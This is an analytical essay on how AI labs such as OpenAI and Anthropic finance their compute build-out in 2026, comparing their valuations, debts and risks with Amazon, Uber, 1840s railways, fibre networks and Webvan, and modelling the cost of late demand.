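OpenAI is asking a high price for its shares. Its valuation is about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with about 21 times for Anthropic at $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI counted revenue the way Anthropic does, its multiple would be about 22. On that basis, a new investor would pay about the same per dollar of sales for OpenAI, which lost $13.5 billion in the quarter, as for Anthropic, which lost $567 million, and the OpenAI shares would be harder to sell. The two valuations are 11% apart at these prices, but one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per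 cent of one another".

OpenAI can wait, since it does not plan to list until 2027, but two investors told the newspaper that it might have to accept less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that Anthropic's listing is now a benchmark for OpenAI's. Before Anthropic listed, investors had to estimate a leading lab's value from private rounds, and OpenAI had more influence over that estimate.

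### Why others borrow on the labs' behalf

The labs themselves have borrowed little. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had no debt and had spent only $46 million on equipment and buildings that quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*. It had about $665 billion of purchase commitments that its balance sheet did not show as debt. Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt by November, in addition to its $900 billion of compute commitments.

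The labs' partners borrow because they can do it more cheaply. A lender earns only interest however well a lab does, so it cares mainly about the chance of default. Suppose safe loans pay 5%, and a lab has a 10% chance of failing within the year, in which case the lender recovers 40 cents on the dollar. To earn 5% on average, the lender must charge 12.2%. If a partner with a 1% chance of failing borrows instead, the rate is 5.7%. On $35 billion of debt, the difference is about $2.3 billion a year. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes its own borrowing expensive.

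Guarantees can bring a lab's costs down in the same way. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. This appears to be the roughly $36 billion deal described in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* in June, when banks were still looking for lenders to share it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion, and the lenders would have to recover the other $6 billion or so from the chips. Broadcom would also lose a customer and much of the value of the Anthropic shares it bought in November.

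Who loses money first depends on who signed the lease. Suppose a lab rents compute from a cloud provider, which leases the building from a developer, which borrowed to build it. If the lab stops paying, the cloud provider still owes rent and takes the first loss. The developer's lenders are safe unless the cloud provider also fails or the lease ends before the developer has repaid the loan. If the lab leased directly from the developer without a guarantee, the developer would take the first loss and its lenders would be next.

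### The size of the debt

The cloud companies have large profits, but they are also raising outside money. In June, Google announced a plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

The US Federal Reserve first studied this financing in detail in November 2026. It found that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had more than $3 trillion of obligations that they did not record as debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). More than $1 trillion of this was leases that had not started. The other $2 trillion or more was contracts that a company must pay whether or not it uses the service, and promises to cover the shortfall if a leased asset loses too much value. The companies' recorded debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

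The $3 trillion is a maximum, spread over many years, and companies will never have to pay out on some of the guarantees. Adding the labs' own commitments to it would also count some buildings twice, because a lab's contract with Microsoft may pay for a data centre that Microsoft leases.

Much of the risk ends up with investors who may not think of themselves as betting on AI. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, related lenders and utilities. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse because investors can't tell who will bear the losses.

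### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

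The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup lending. The total is close to the Fed's $3 trillion plus $800 billion, though the two central banks counted different groups of companies.

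Their bond figures look further apart. The Bank's $305 billion is about 8% of the year's bonds from companies with good credit ratings, while the Fed puts the share for advanced computing at about 31%. The Fed leaves out banks and other financial companies, which issue a large share of bonds, and it counts a wider range of computing debt, more than $680 billion by October.

The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Nasdaq shares had recently lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week before partly recovering, but the Bank found little damage in other markets. The Bank also thinks the demand for capital to finance AI may be raising interest rates around the world, which could hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI.

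### How growth feeds on itself, and how it can reverse

In an AI lab, Hoffman and Yeh's feedback loop includes compute as well as staff and capital. Fast growth increases the lab's valuation, which lets it raise more money while giving up a smaller share of the company. The compute it buys with that money supports further growth.

A high valuation makes large losses easier to finance. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could cover the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027 by selling shares worth 3.2% of the company. But a revenue shortfall would increase its burn and could also lower its valuation. Suppose its 2027 revenue came in 20% below the $105 billion it forecasts, about as far below plan as its sales were in late 2026. If its costs stayed the same, it would burn $61 billion. If its valuation also fell by 20%, it would have to sell 6.1% of the company to cover that. If investors also halved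 the price they would pay per dollar of revenue, it would have to sell 12.2%.

OpenAI could survive a year like that, but several in a row would leave its existing owners with much less. It could also cut its research spending, at the risk of weaker models and slower growth.

Part of the loop may already have reversed for OpenAI. Landymore reports that the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 held back its sales in October and November, and that investors have become hesitant to invest more. There is no evidence yet that scarcer capital has reduced OpenAI's compute, since the company still planned in December to spend $750 billion by 2030. Anthropic's growth slowed too, but it had raised its money before anyone could tell whether the slowdown would last.

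## Earlier races to build ahead of demand: Amazon, Uber, railways, fibre networks and Webvan

Like Anthropic, Amazon raised its money just before growth slowed. It sold €690 million of notes in February 2000, a month before internet shares began to crash, and might have run out of cash without them. Uber lost more than $30 billion before it made an annual operating profit. British railways in the 1840s and American fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s cost their investors fortunes but stayed in use, while the online grocer Webvan closed after two years and left little behind. These cases help explain why the strategy worked or failed, but famous cases are a poor sample, so the studies of dot-com companies and startups described earlier are better evidence of how often it works.

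### Amazon, 1995 to 2003

Amazon opened as an online bookshop in July 1995 and spent the next five years adding warehouses, software and new lines of goods. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, set out his reasons for putting growth first in a 1997 letter, reprinted in Amazon's *2001 Annual Report*. He believed that scale was central to the business, and he wanted to win customers while larger retailers were still getting organised. Amazon's warehouse space grew from 50,000 to 285,000 square feet in 1997, and by the end of 2001 the company was renting about 4 million square feet in the United States.

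Lenders supplied most of the money. Amazon's long-term debt rose from $77 million at the end of 1997 to $2.1 billion at the end of 2000, largely through convertible notes. The last big sale, whose terms Amazon set on 11 February 2000, raised about $680 million at the exchange rate of the time (Amazon, 2000). The notes paid 6.875% interest. Lenders could swap them for shares, and Amazon had until 2010 to repay the rest.

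A year later, Amazon forecast in *Fourth Quarter 2000 Pro Forma Operating Loss Improves* (2001) that it would have a little over $650 million in cash and securities at the end of March 2001, after paying suppliers for its Christmas stock. Without the notes it would have had almost nothing, and it had no bank credit line.

Customers also supplied cash. They paid by credit card when they ordered, a typical item spent about 20 days in the warehouse, and Amazon paid its suppliers after about 50 days. Amazon (2004) calls this a "negative operating cycle". The goods it sold in 2003 cost about $11 million a day, so holding customers' money for about 30 days before paying suppliers gave it roughly $330 million free of interest. That sum grew with sales, so it helped fund further growth, but it would have shrunk if sales had fallen or suppliers had demanded faster payment.

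Bezos thought about 15% of retail sales might eventually move online. Amazon's sales grew 68% in 2000, and it forecast growth of 20% to 30% for 2001. Sales grew only 13% that year, and its American sales of books, music and videos, the original business, fell 1%. Amazon cut 1,300 jobs, closed a warehouse in Georgia and left another in Seattle idle through the Christmas season. It still owed rent on both buildings, which together made up more than a fifth of its American warehouse space.

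Amazon's orders nevertheless became more profitable. The last column of the table shows what remained of each $100 of sales after the company had paid for the goods, shipping and warehouse work, but before marketing, technology and office costs.

| Year | Sales ($ billion) | Operating result ($ million) | Cash from operations ($ million) | Left from $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.64 | −606 | −91 | $3 |
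| 2000 | 2.76 | −864 | −130 | $9 |
| 2001 | 3.12 | −412 | −120 | $14 |
| 2002 | 3.93 | +64 | +174 | $15 |
| 2003 | 5.26 | +271 | +392 | $15 |

Amazon spent about $11 of each $100 of sales on marketing in 1999 and $4 in 2001. Over the same period, each $100 of sales went from losing $7 to contributing $9 towards fixed costs. Net losses from 1999 to 2001 came to $2.7 billion, but operations used only $341 million in cash, because much of the loss came from writing down companies and shares that Amazon had bought.

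Many investors expected Amazon to fail anyway. Suria, Tung and Kim (2001) forecast in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues*, a report for the investment bank Lehman Brothers, that its cash would fall to $125 million by the end of 2001. They assumed that nervous suppliers would ask for faster payment, nearly halving what Amazon owed them. Suppliers instead continued to wait about 49 days for payment, and Amazon ended the year with $997 million. The worry was reasonable because Amazon had a very low credit rating and the report itself gave suppliers who read it a reason to demand payment sooner.

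The dot-com crash changed Bezos's mind about speed. Amazon had bought stakes in the online shops Pets.com and living.com because he believed companies were in a "land rush" to claim each market before somebody else did. Both shops closed in 2000. In *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders*, Bezos (2001) admitted that he had greatly underestimated how much time there would be to enter these markets. He still argued that scale mattered, because online selling had high fixed costs that a medium-sized shop could not cover. His experience supports spending to reach an efficient size, but it counts against the idea that a company must get there first.

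Amazon's shares fell from a high of $91.50 in early 2000 to $5.97 in 2001, and people who had bought at the top did not recover their money until 2007. Noteholders kept receiving their interest. The company made its first annual operating profit in 2002 and its first net profit, $35 million, in 2003. Amazon told investors not to read much into the net profit, because a change in how it treated loans between its subsidiaries had added $36 million. American online sales reached Bezos's 15% share only around 2020.

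### Uber and the price of a ride

Uber owned almost no cars. Starting in San Francisco in 2010, it built a market with enough drivers to reach riders within minutes and enough riders to keep the drivers busy. It attracted both groups by undercharging riders and paying drivers bonuses. Investors put in more than $20 billion before Uber listed its shares in May 2019, and the listing raised about $8 billion more. In its prospectus, Uber estimated its potential market at $5.7 trillion a year, a figure that included nearly every journey by car or public transport.

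Many people wanted cheap rides, but riders and drivers could also use Lyft, Uber's main American rival, so each company had to match the other's discounts. Lyft lost $911 million in 2018 and Uber had an operating loss of about $3 billion that year, but neither drove the other out of the market.

Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China, according to its chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick. In August 2016 it ended the subsidy race with its local rival, Didi, by selling Didi the business for a stake of about 18% in the combined company. Didi also invested $1 billion in Uber. Uber's losses had in effect bought it a share of the winner, although that share lost much of its value after the Chinese government cracked down on Didi in 2021.

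By the end of 2022 Uber had accumulated losses of $32.8 billion. In 2023 it made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion. The table, calculated from its annual reports, compares 2023 with 2019. "Bookings" are everything customers paid, including the drivers' share and the price of delivered meals.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips and deliveries | 6.9 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Bookings | $65 billion | $138 billion |
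| Average booking | $9.40 | $14.60 |
| Of each $100 booked: Uber's revenue | $21.80 | $27.00 |
| Of each $100 booked: costs other than share pay | $27.90 | $24.80 |
| Of each $100 booked: pay in shares | $7.10 | $1.40 |
| Operating result per $100 booked | −$13.20 | +$0.80 |

Trips rose by 37% and the average booking by 55%, while American consumer prices rose by about 19%. Excluding pay in shares, which the stock market listing inflated in 2019, Uber's result improved by about $8.30 per $100 booked. Roughly $5 of that came from keeping a larger cut and $3 from lower costs. This makes higher charges look more important than scale, but the split is uncertain for two reasons. Food delivery grew quickly, and a meal costs more than a short ride. In Britain, Uber also began to count whole fares as revenue and drivers' pay as a cost, which raised both figures. Higher charges and scale each explain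 part of the improvement, and neither depended on a monopoly, because Lyft was still competing.

Uber's riders got years of cheap travel. Early backers sold at a large profit, while investors who bought when the company went public had gained about a third by the end of 2023, less than the wider stock market. Taxi drivers who had borrowed to buy licences in cities such as New York were among the biggest losers.

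### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,240 miles of railway in 1844. A mile had cost roughly £35,700 to build and took in £3,280 a year, or 9% of its construction cost, before operating costs. Investors wanted more lines, and Parliament, which had to approve each one, authorised companies to raise roughly £230 million between 1845 and 1847, when annual output was around £550 million. Companies never built a large part of what Parliament approved, but Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies technology manias, estimates that their spending would still equal $4 trillion to $5 trillion in an economy the size of America's. In 1847 the railways employed about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers.

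Individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters, supplied nearly all the money for the railways. They usually bought shares in instalments. An investor might put down £5 for a £50 share and owe the other £45 whenever the company called for it. The calls continued after share prices fell, so investors had to keep paying for shares that had lost value. An AI lab with a long compute contract is in a similar position, because it may have to keep paying even if demand falls short.

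Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would not be enough traffic. Simple arithmetic supports him. In 1845 about 2,500 miles of track brought in £8.8 million. For 8,000 miles to earn as much per mile, railway revenue would have had to triple within a few years. In 1850 more than 6,000 miles brought in about £13 million, or about £2,000 a mile, some 40% less than in 1845. If running the trains used up half of that, the owners and lenders earned around 3% a year on track that had cost £35,000 a mile.

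Railway traffic grew quickly, but not as fast as the track. The busiest routes already had lines, so the new ones served smaller towns or took passengers from existing railways. A forecaster who multiplied the old revenue per mile by the new mileage would have missed both effects.

The best-known index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë, who lost heavily, wrote of many people "deprived almost of their daily bread". Historians disagree about whether investors ignored the evidence, though on either account their long-run forecasts were wrong. Gareth Campbell, an economic historian, concluded that they priced shares sensibly for the dividends of the next few years but failed to look further ahead.

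In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes the earlier British railway mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for its investors. It was comparable to about $2 trillion of investment in a modern American-sized economy. People who remembered it had some reason to expect another boom to be profitable too. Speculation alone is therefore weak evidence that a building boom will fail.

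### American fibre networks, 1996 to 2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone and data markets to more competition. Companies such as Global Crossing, Level 3 and Qwest then laid fibre-optic cable across the country and under the oceans. They borrowed heavily, partly from equipment makers. By 2000, Lucent had promised its customers around $8 billion in financing, much as Nvidia and Amazon now invest in AI labs that buy from them.

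The builders justified the spending with a false figure for traffic growth. In an April 1998 paper, the US Commerce Department said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days and attributed the estimate to UUNet, a large internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) notes that the department cited a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. Odlyzko (2010) later told a mailing list of network engineers that UUNet's executives had mostly meant the capacity of their own network rather than traffic across all networks. The claim spread, and in a book published in 2000, Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, wrote that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days.

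Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that traffic was actually doubling about once a year. That was still very fast, but traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 12.6 times in a year and nearly 25,000 times in four years, compared with 16 times in four years if it doubles annually.

The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated in 2001 that carriers were using only 2.6% of their fibre capacity. If traffic doubles yearly, filling the rest takes more than five years, and longer if better equipment lets each strand carry more. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, also warned that the glut would take a long time to absorb. Some spare fibre was sensible, since digging the trench costs far more than adding strands to it. But Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to TaoSecurity, which cites The Economist.

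Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in the largest American bankruptcy until then, although it had also falsified its accounts. Shareholders lost nearly everything and lenders lost much of what they were owed. The next owners did better. In 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, and in 2011 Level 3 agreed to buy the whole company for about $1.9 billion in shares and take on its debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia had lent Global Crossing more money in the meantime, so its gain was smaller than those prices suggest.

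Internet companies and their users gained too, because the glut made bandwidth cheap. Amazon benefited early. Its 2001 report lists falling prices for data and telecommunications, "due to market overcapacity", among the reasons its technology spending fell that year.

### Webvan

Webvan began delivering groceries in the San Francisco area in June 1999. A month later it hired the engineering company Bechtel to build 26 automated warehouses for $1 billion, before it knew whether its first, in Oakland, could make money. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco* attributes the hurry to Amazon's recent purchase of a stake in a rival, HomeGrocer, and to investors who were eagerly funding internet companies that promised to grow fast. David Beirne, one of Webvan's backers, said that "in order to raise the money, we had to promise investors rapid growth".

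Nearly all of the $1.2 billion Webvan raised came from selling shares. It listed in November 1999 at $15 a share, and the price reached $34 on the first day. Webvan's *Form 8-K* (2001) shows that the company owed less than $90 million when it failed, so shareholders bore almost all of the loss. Two-thirds of the book value of its remaining assets was goodwill, mostly the premium it paid for HomeGrocer in 2000.

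Webvan planned for each warehouse to handle 8,000 orders a day, averaging $103 each, and to break even at half that volume by its fifth quarter, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Webvan*. After five quarters, the Oakland warehouse was handling 2,350 orders a day and needed at least 3,300 to break even, according to Supermarket News. By early 2001 it was down to 2,160, or 27% of its capacity. The Los Angeles Times' *For Web Grocer, the Time Is Overripe* reported that nobody knew whether the machinery could handle 8,000 orders a day.

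More orders might not have saved Webvan. About half the people who tried it never ordered again, and the average customer ordered less than twice in three months. Its vans made about 2.3 deliveries an hour. At the $25 to $35 an hour for a driver quoted in The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001), the driver cost $11 to $15 per delivery. If Webvan kept a quarter of a $70 order after paying for the food, it had $17.50 to cover the driver, the van, the warehouse staff and everything else. In 2000 it lost $453 million on sales of $178 million.

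Webvan closed in July 2001, and most of its 2,000 employees lost their jobs. Apart from two years of subsidised groceries for its customers, it left little behind. Its founder, Louis Borders, asked the bankruptcy court to let him buy its software by paying $2.5 million and assuming some debt.

Two competitors did better while spending less. HomeGrocer used simpler, cheaper warehouses, and the one in Fullerton, California, was bringing in more cash than it used in early 2001 while still running on HomeGrocer's own system. Tesco, a British supermarket chain, gauged demand before paying for capacity to meet it. It tested online orders at a single store in 1996, with staff picking goods from the existing shelves, and charged for delivery. By 2001 analysts expected online groceries to earn it about $22 million on sales of $420 million.

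### How investors can lose and everyone else gain

Defenders of building ahead of demand often point to railways and fibre networks, where investors lost money but the public kept the track and cable. This argument can be correct, because an owner's earnings from an asset are only part of its value.

Suppose investors spend £100 on a railway that turns out to be worth £60 to them, a loss of £40. If passengers and shippers get £50 of benefit beyond the fares they pay, the country has received £110 for its £100. If a second company builds a parallel line and splits the traffic, the country has spent another £100 for little extra benefit. So some of the investors' losses go to customers through lower prices, and some are waste.

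The argument also holds only if the asset stays useful after the company fails. Bankruptcy helped put fibre to use, because new owners who paid a small fraction of the building cost could profit at low prices. It did little for Webvan's warehouses, which had few other uses. The fair comparison is with what people would otherwise have built. Fibre laid five years later would have carried the same traffic, and the money could have earned a return in the meantime.

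Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the railway mania benefited the British economy as a whole. Odlyzko (2016) adds that although the network was inefficient, central planners in the 1840s would probably have designed a worse one, because hardly anyone understood where the traffic would come from. That defence applies to any technology whose uses are still unclear, but it is no consolation to investors and doesn't show that they spent the right amount.

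### How closely the cases match today's AI labs

The table compares the five cases with today's labs. The lab entries come from the contracts, accounts and customer data described in earlier sections.

| Case | How long the assets last | Whether customers stayed | Debt or equity | Whether each sale covered its own cost | How late demand was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Warehouse leases mostly ran 10 years or more | Yes: repeat customers placed 75% of orders in late 2000 | Mostly convertible debt due in 2009 and 2010 | Barely in 1999, comfortably by 2001 | About a year behind plan |
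| Uber | Few physical assets | Weakly: many used Lyft too | Mostly equity | Often not, during the price wars | Early, but at subsidised fares |
| Railways | Many decades | Yes, where there was one line | Mostly equity, in instalments | Yes, before the cost of building | Many lines never earned the expected return |
| Fibre | 20 years or more | Buyers followed falling prices | Heavy debt | Yes, before the cost of building | Five years or more |
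| Webvan | Warehouses could have lasted decades | About half did not return | Nearly all equity | No | About two decades |
| AI labs | Chips about five years, buildings and power lines much longer | 20% to 45% of subscribers after a year; businesses spend more but switch | Equity at the labs, debt at their partners | Yes, before research | Unknown; OpenAI is about 20% below plan |

**Amazon** is the most encouraging precedent for the labs. Its sales growth fell sharply and investors expected bankruptcy, but it survived because it had raised cash in time and each sale earned more than it cost. Anthropic resembles Amazon in all these respects, except that investors do not expect it to go bankrupt. Amazon's losses were much smaller, however. Its operating losses from 1997 to 2001 totalled $2.0 billion, which OpenAI lost in about two weeks of the third quarter of 2026, without adjusting for inflation.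 Amazon could also cut back without losing its customers, while a lab that cuts research may soon have an inferior model. At the end of 2003, all of Amazon's debts, leases and purchase obligations equalled about seven months of sales, compared with 13 years of sales for Anthropic's compute commitments.

Uber's history resembles the AI labs' contest for subscribers. Customers use several services, rivals match each other's prices, and profit arrives once the discounts end. Labs will find it harder than Uber did to raise prices, because anyone can run an open-weight model, while Uber had no free competitor. Labs are also more exposed to a fall in demand. Uber's drivers supplied their own cars, so much of its cost disappeared along with the fares when travel collapsed in 2020, but a lab would still owe its compute bill.

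The AI build-out most resembles the railways in the size of the bet and the way investors committed to pay for it over several years. Labs may also repeat a forecasting error. Railway promoters assumed that new lines would earn as much as the best ones, and a lab makes the same mistake if it expects its next million business customers to spend as much as the software companies that came first. But AI customers can change supplier within a day, which a town with one railway could not do.

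Of these earlier races, fibre is the most similar to AI in its financing, with suppliers lending to customers, heavy debt and growth figures that people repeated without checking. But carriers left most of their cable unused from the start, whereas AI chips have been in heavy use, though the shortage seemed to be easing by late 2026. Today's largest builders are also much richer than Global Crossing was. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July 2026, some with 40-year terms, its operations were bringing in $148.5 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026). Investors bought the bonds but required slightly higher interest.

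Critics' favourite comparison is Webvan, which, like the labs, ordered capacity based on a forecast and out of fear of a rival. But the comparison is weak on the point that mattered most, because Webvan lost money on its deliveries and more customers could have made its losses worse. A lab usually makes money serving a paying customer, and the labs' combined sales of $27 billion in a quarter show that many people want the product.

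None of the five had assets that lose value as fast as AI chips. If an asset can earn the same amount every year of its life and investors want a 10% return, a two-year delay in demand removes about 18% of the value of a railway that lasts 50 years, 20% of the value of a cable that lasts 20, and 46% of the value of a chip that lasts five. If newer chips also reduce what the old one can earn by 30% a year, the loss is 66%. A second owner who buys the chips cheaply out of a bankruptcy has the same problem, with less time left to profit from them.

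Unused fibre depressed prices for years because it did not wear out. Chips become obsolete quickly, so a glut of them should clear sooner if companies stop buying. The buildings, grid connections and published research would stay useful for longer than the chips. But most of the public benefit from surplus chips would have to come as cheap AI within about five years, whereas the railways served users for generations.

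## What happens when demand falls short

AI chips lose value quickly, and labs rent most of theirs under contracts that require payment whether or not customers have arrived. A lab can therefore correctly predict how much AI people will eventually buy and still run out of money if customers buy it a year later than expected.

### What a delay costs

A hypothetical lab plans revenue of $50 billion, $100 billion and $200 billion over three years. It has signed contracts for compute that will cost $40 billion, $80 billion and $160 billion, partly to serve customers and partly for research, and its other costs are $20 billion a year. If revenue meets the plan, the lab loses $10 billion in the first year, breaks even in the second and makes $20 billion in the third, for a total profit of $10 billion.

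Now suppose growth arrives a year late, and revenue is 50, 50 and 100. The lab still loses 10 in the first year, as planned, but then it loses 50 and 80, for a total loss of 140. It discovers the problem in the second year, when it has already ordered the third year's compute. If it started with 60 in cash, it would have nothing left when its largest bill arrived.

The late lab misses 150 of revenue, 50 in the second year and 100 in the third. If shorter delays cost proportionally less, then for a delay of d years, up to one year,

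result = 10 − 150·d

The planned profit disappears if growth is 24 days late. The same delay costs more under a more ambitious plan. If the lab had expected revenue to triple each year, from 50 to 150 to 450, a one-year delay would reduce total revenue by 400.

The lab loses less if it can cancel some of its compute. The table shows its result after three years if it can cancel none, a quarter or half of the compute in the second and third years. It cancels only compute it doesn't need, so it always keeps at least 80 of compute for every 100 of revenue, the ratio in the plan.

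| Growth arrives | No right to cancel | Can cancel a quarter | Can cancel half |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Six months late | −65 | −5 | −5 |
| One year late | −140 | −80 | −20 |
| Two years late | −190 | −130 | −70 |

A provider will want payment for this flexibility. If it charged 10% more for the second and third years, the lab would pay an extra 24 and end 14 behind even if growth came on time. So labs with thin margins, which need this protection most, can't easily afford it.

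Late growth also leaves a loss that takes years to recover. Suppose the lab's compute bill then stays at 160 and its revenue reaches 200 in the fourth year. It earns 20 a year from then on and needs seven years to recover the 140 it lost, but its chips last about five.

### From idle chips to a forced sale

In its second year, the late lab has enough compute to support 100 of revenue but sells only 50, so half its compute, worth 40, is spare. The simplest response is to give the spare chips to researchers. This doesn't raise the compute bill and may produce a better model, but it brings in no cash.

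If the lab resold its spare compute at half price in both years, it would recover 60 and cut its loss from 140 to 80. Half price may be optimistic, because labs are likely to have spare chips at the same time, and rental rates were already falling in late 2026. The most likely customer is also a rival, which can use the chips to improve a competing model.

A lab can cut prices to put its idle chips to use. It has already paid for them, so extra customers cost it almost nothing to serve. But after a 20% price cut, use must rise by 25% to keep revenue level, which is unlikely if rivals match the cut. The lab could also raise prices, but a 10% increase brings in more revenue only if the lab loses less than about 9% of its sales, and customers can switch to open-weight models.

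Advertising earns money from people who won't subscribe, though it takes time to build and may reduce their trust in the lab. Dropping weak products saves staff and support costs straight away, but it saves compute only if the lab can cancel that capacity or use it elsewhere. The lab also gives up the chance that those products would have grown.

Research is the largest cost a lab controls, but cutting it saves less than its size suggests because the lab must pay for chips under contract whether or not researchers use them. The lab can still save on researchers' pay and training data, and it can let short-term chip rentals expire. Anthropic's expensive short-term compute, for example, would have been the easiest part of its bill to cut.

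If a lab cuts research, the damage appears later, when its next model disappoints. Amodei said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with the journalist Emily Chang, that customers have some inertia but that Anthropic had never relied on it. A lab whose customers would leave for better models will want to cut research last.

If these measures fail, the lab has to ask its compute providers for better terms. In its third year, the lab owes 160 and has 80 left after its other costs. A provider that refuses could lose its tenant and have to re-rent the whole site at half price, for 80. If it lets the lab keep half the capacity for 80 and re-rents the rest at half price, it gets 120. The provider therefore has a good reason to agree, though it may ask for shares in the lab or a longer contract in return. Other suppliers may then hear about the deal and demand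 payment in advance, as analysts feared Amazon's suppliers would in 2001.

New investors could also cover the gap, but in return for 140 they would own 14% of the lab at a valuation of 1,000, including the new money, and 35% at 400. A lower valuation also makes it harder to keep staff, who take much of their pay in shares. If OpenAI's share price halved, the company would have to give employees twice as many shares, or more cash, to pay them the same.

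Amodei told Chang that raising money is a "buffer against this cone of uncertainty" and costs existing owners little. That is true while a lab's valuation is high, so labs should raise money before they need it, as Anthropic did.

### How weaker labs have ended

A lab that can't raise money on acceptable terms has to sell or close. Several have sold, often through a deal in which a larger company hires the researchers and licenses the technology without buying the lab. The payment figures for the first three labs below come from press reports.

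| Lab | Date | Outcome | Money raised | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft hired most of the staff | About $1.5 billion | About $650 million |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired the chief executive and many colleagues | About $415 million | About $330 million |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google hired the founders and some researchers | About $190 million | About $2.7 billion |
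| xAI | February 2026 | SpaceX bought the company | Tens of billions of dollars | $250 billion in shares |

Inflection is a particularly relevant case because Hoffman was one of its founders. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, largely to buy computing power. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but earned almost nothing. Less than nine months after the fundraising, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. Inflection continued as a smaller company selling to businesses.

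Adept, which built agents that operate office software, said it would have had to devote much of its attention to fundraising to keep training its own large models. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, but few of them paid. Google mainly wanted Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher who had helped invent the design behind modern language models. Character.AI then relied more on other developers' models.

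xAI's sale is weaker evidence about what a struggling lab is worth. Elon Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so no outside bidder tested the $250 billion price. But the deal solved xAI's funding problem, since SpaceX had other businesses and sold shares to the public in June.

Most investors in these labs seem to have recovered their money, and those in Character.AI made a large profit. Investors in OpenAI can't count on the same result. Even a fifth of the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking would be $250 billion, and only a few companies could pay that or persuade competition regulators to allow the purchase. A buyer could instead hire the researchers without taking on the compute contracts, but the cloud providers would then have claims on a company that had lost its best staff.

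### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI was far from this point in December 2026, but its sales had begun to fall behind its plan. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. The shortfall fits the forecast Dina described in October, a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have brought the run rate to about $62.6 billion by the end of November, and the actual figure was 20% lower. To reach $70 billion on time, OpenAI would need to grow 40% in December.

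Landymore reports that insiders blame customers who have not increased their spending. According to the Wall Street Journal, demand slowed among both consumers and businesses, and the reception of GPT-6.2 made things worse. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of the model and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was also gaining users on OpenRouter.

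OpenAI replied that its advertising was growing rapidly, that it saw new business in cybersecurity and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. The enterprise growth doesn't contradict the report, because the stall came after the third quarter. Advertising was running at about $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday peak, so doubling it would close only about a quarter of the $12.6 billion gap.

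Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has told staff to make "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). If the phrase has its usual sense, the measure would favour products that sell soon over long research projects. It also ignores costs, so it would reward a discount that brought in $100 of sales even if those sales cost $120 to serve.

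Two flat months prove little about OpenAI's future, because growth could recover as it did in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly revenue grew only about 18% between the first and second quarters of that year, then nearly 50% in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to newer models and business products.

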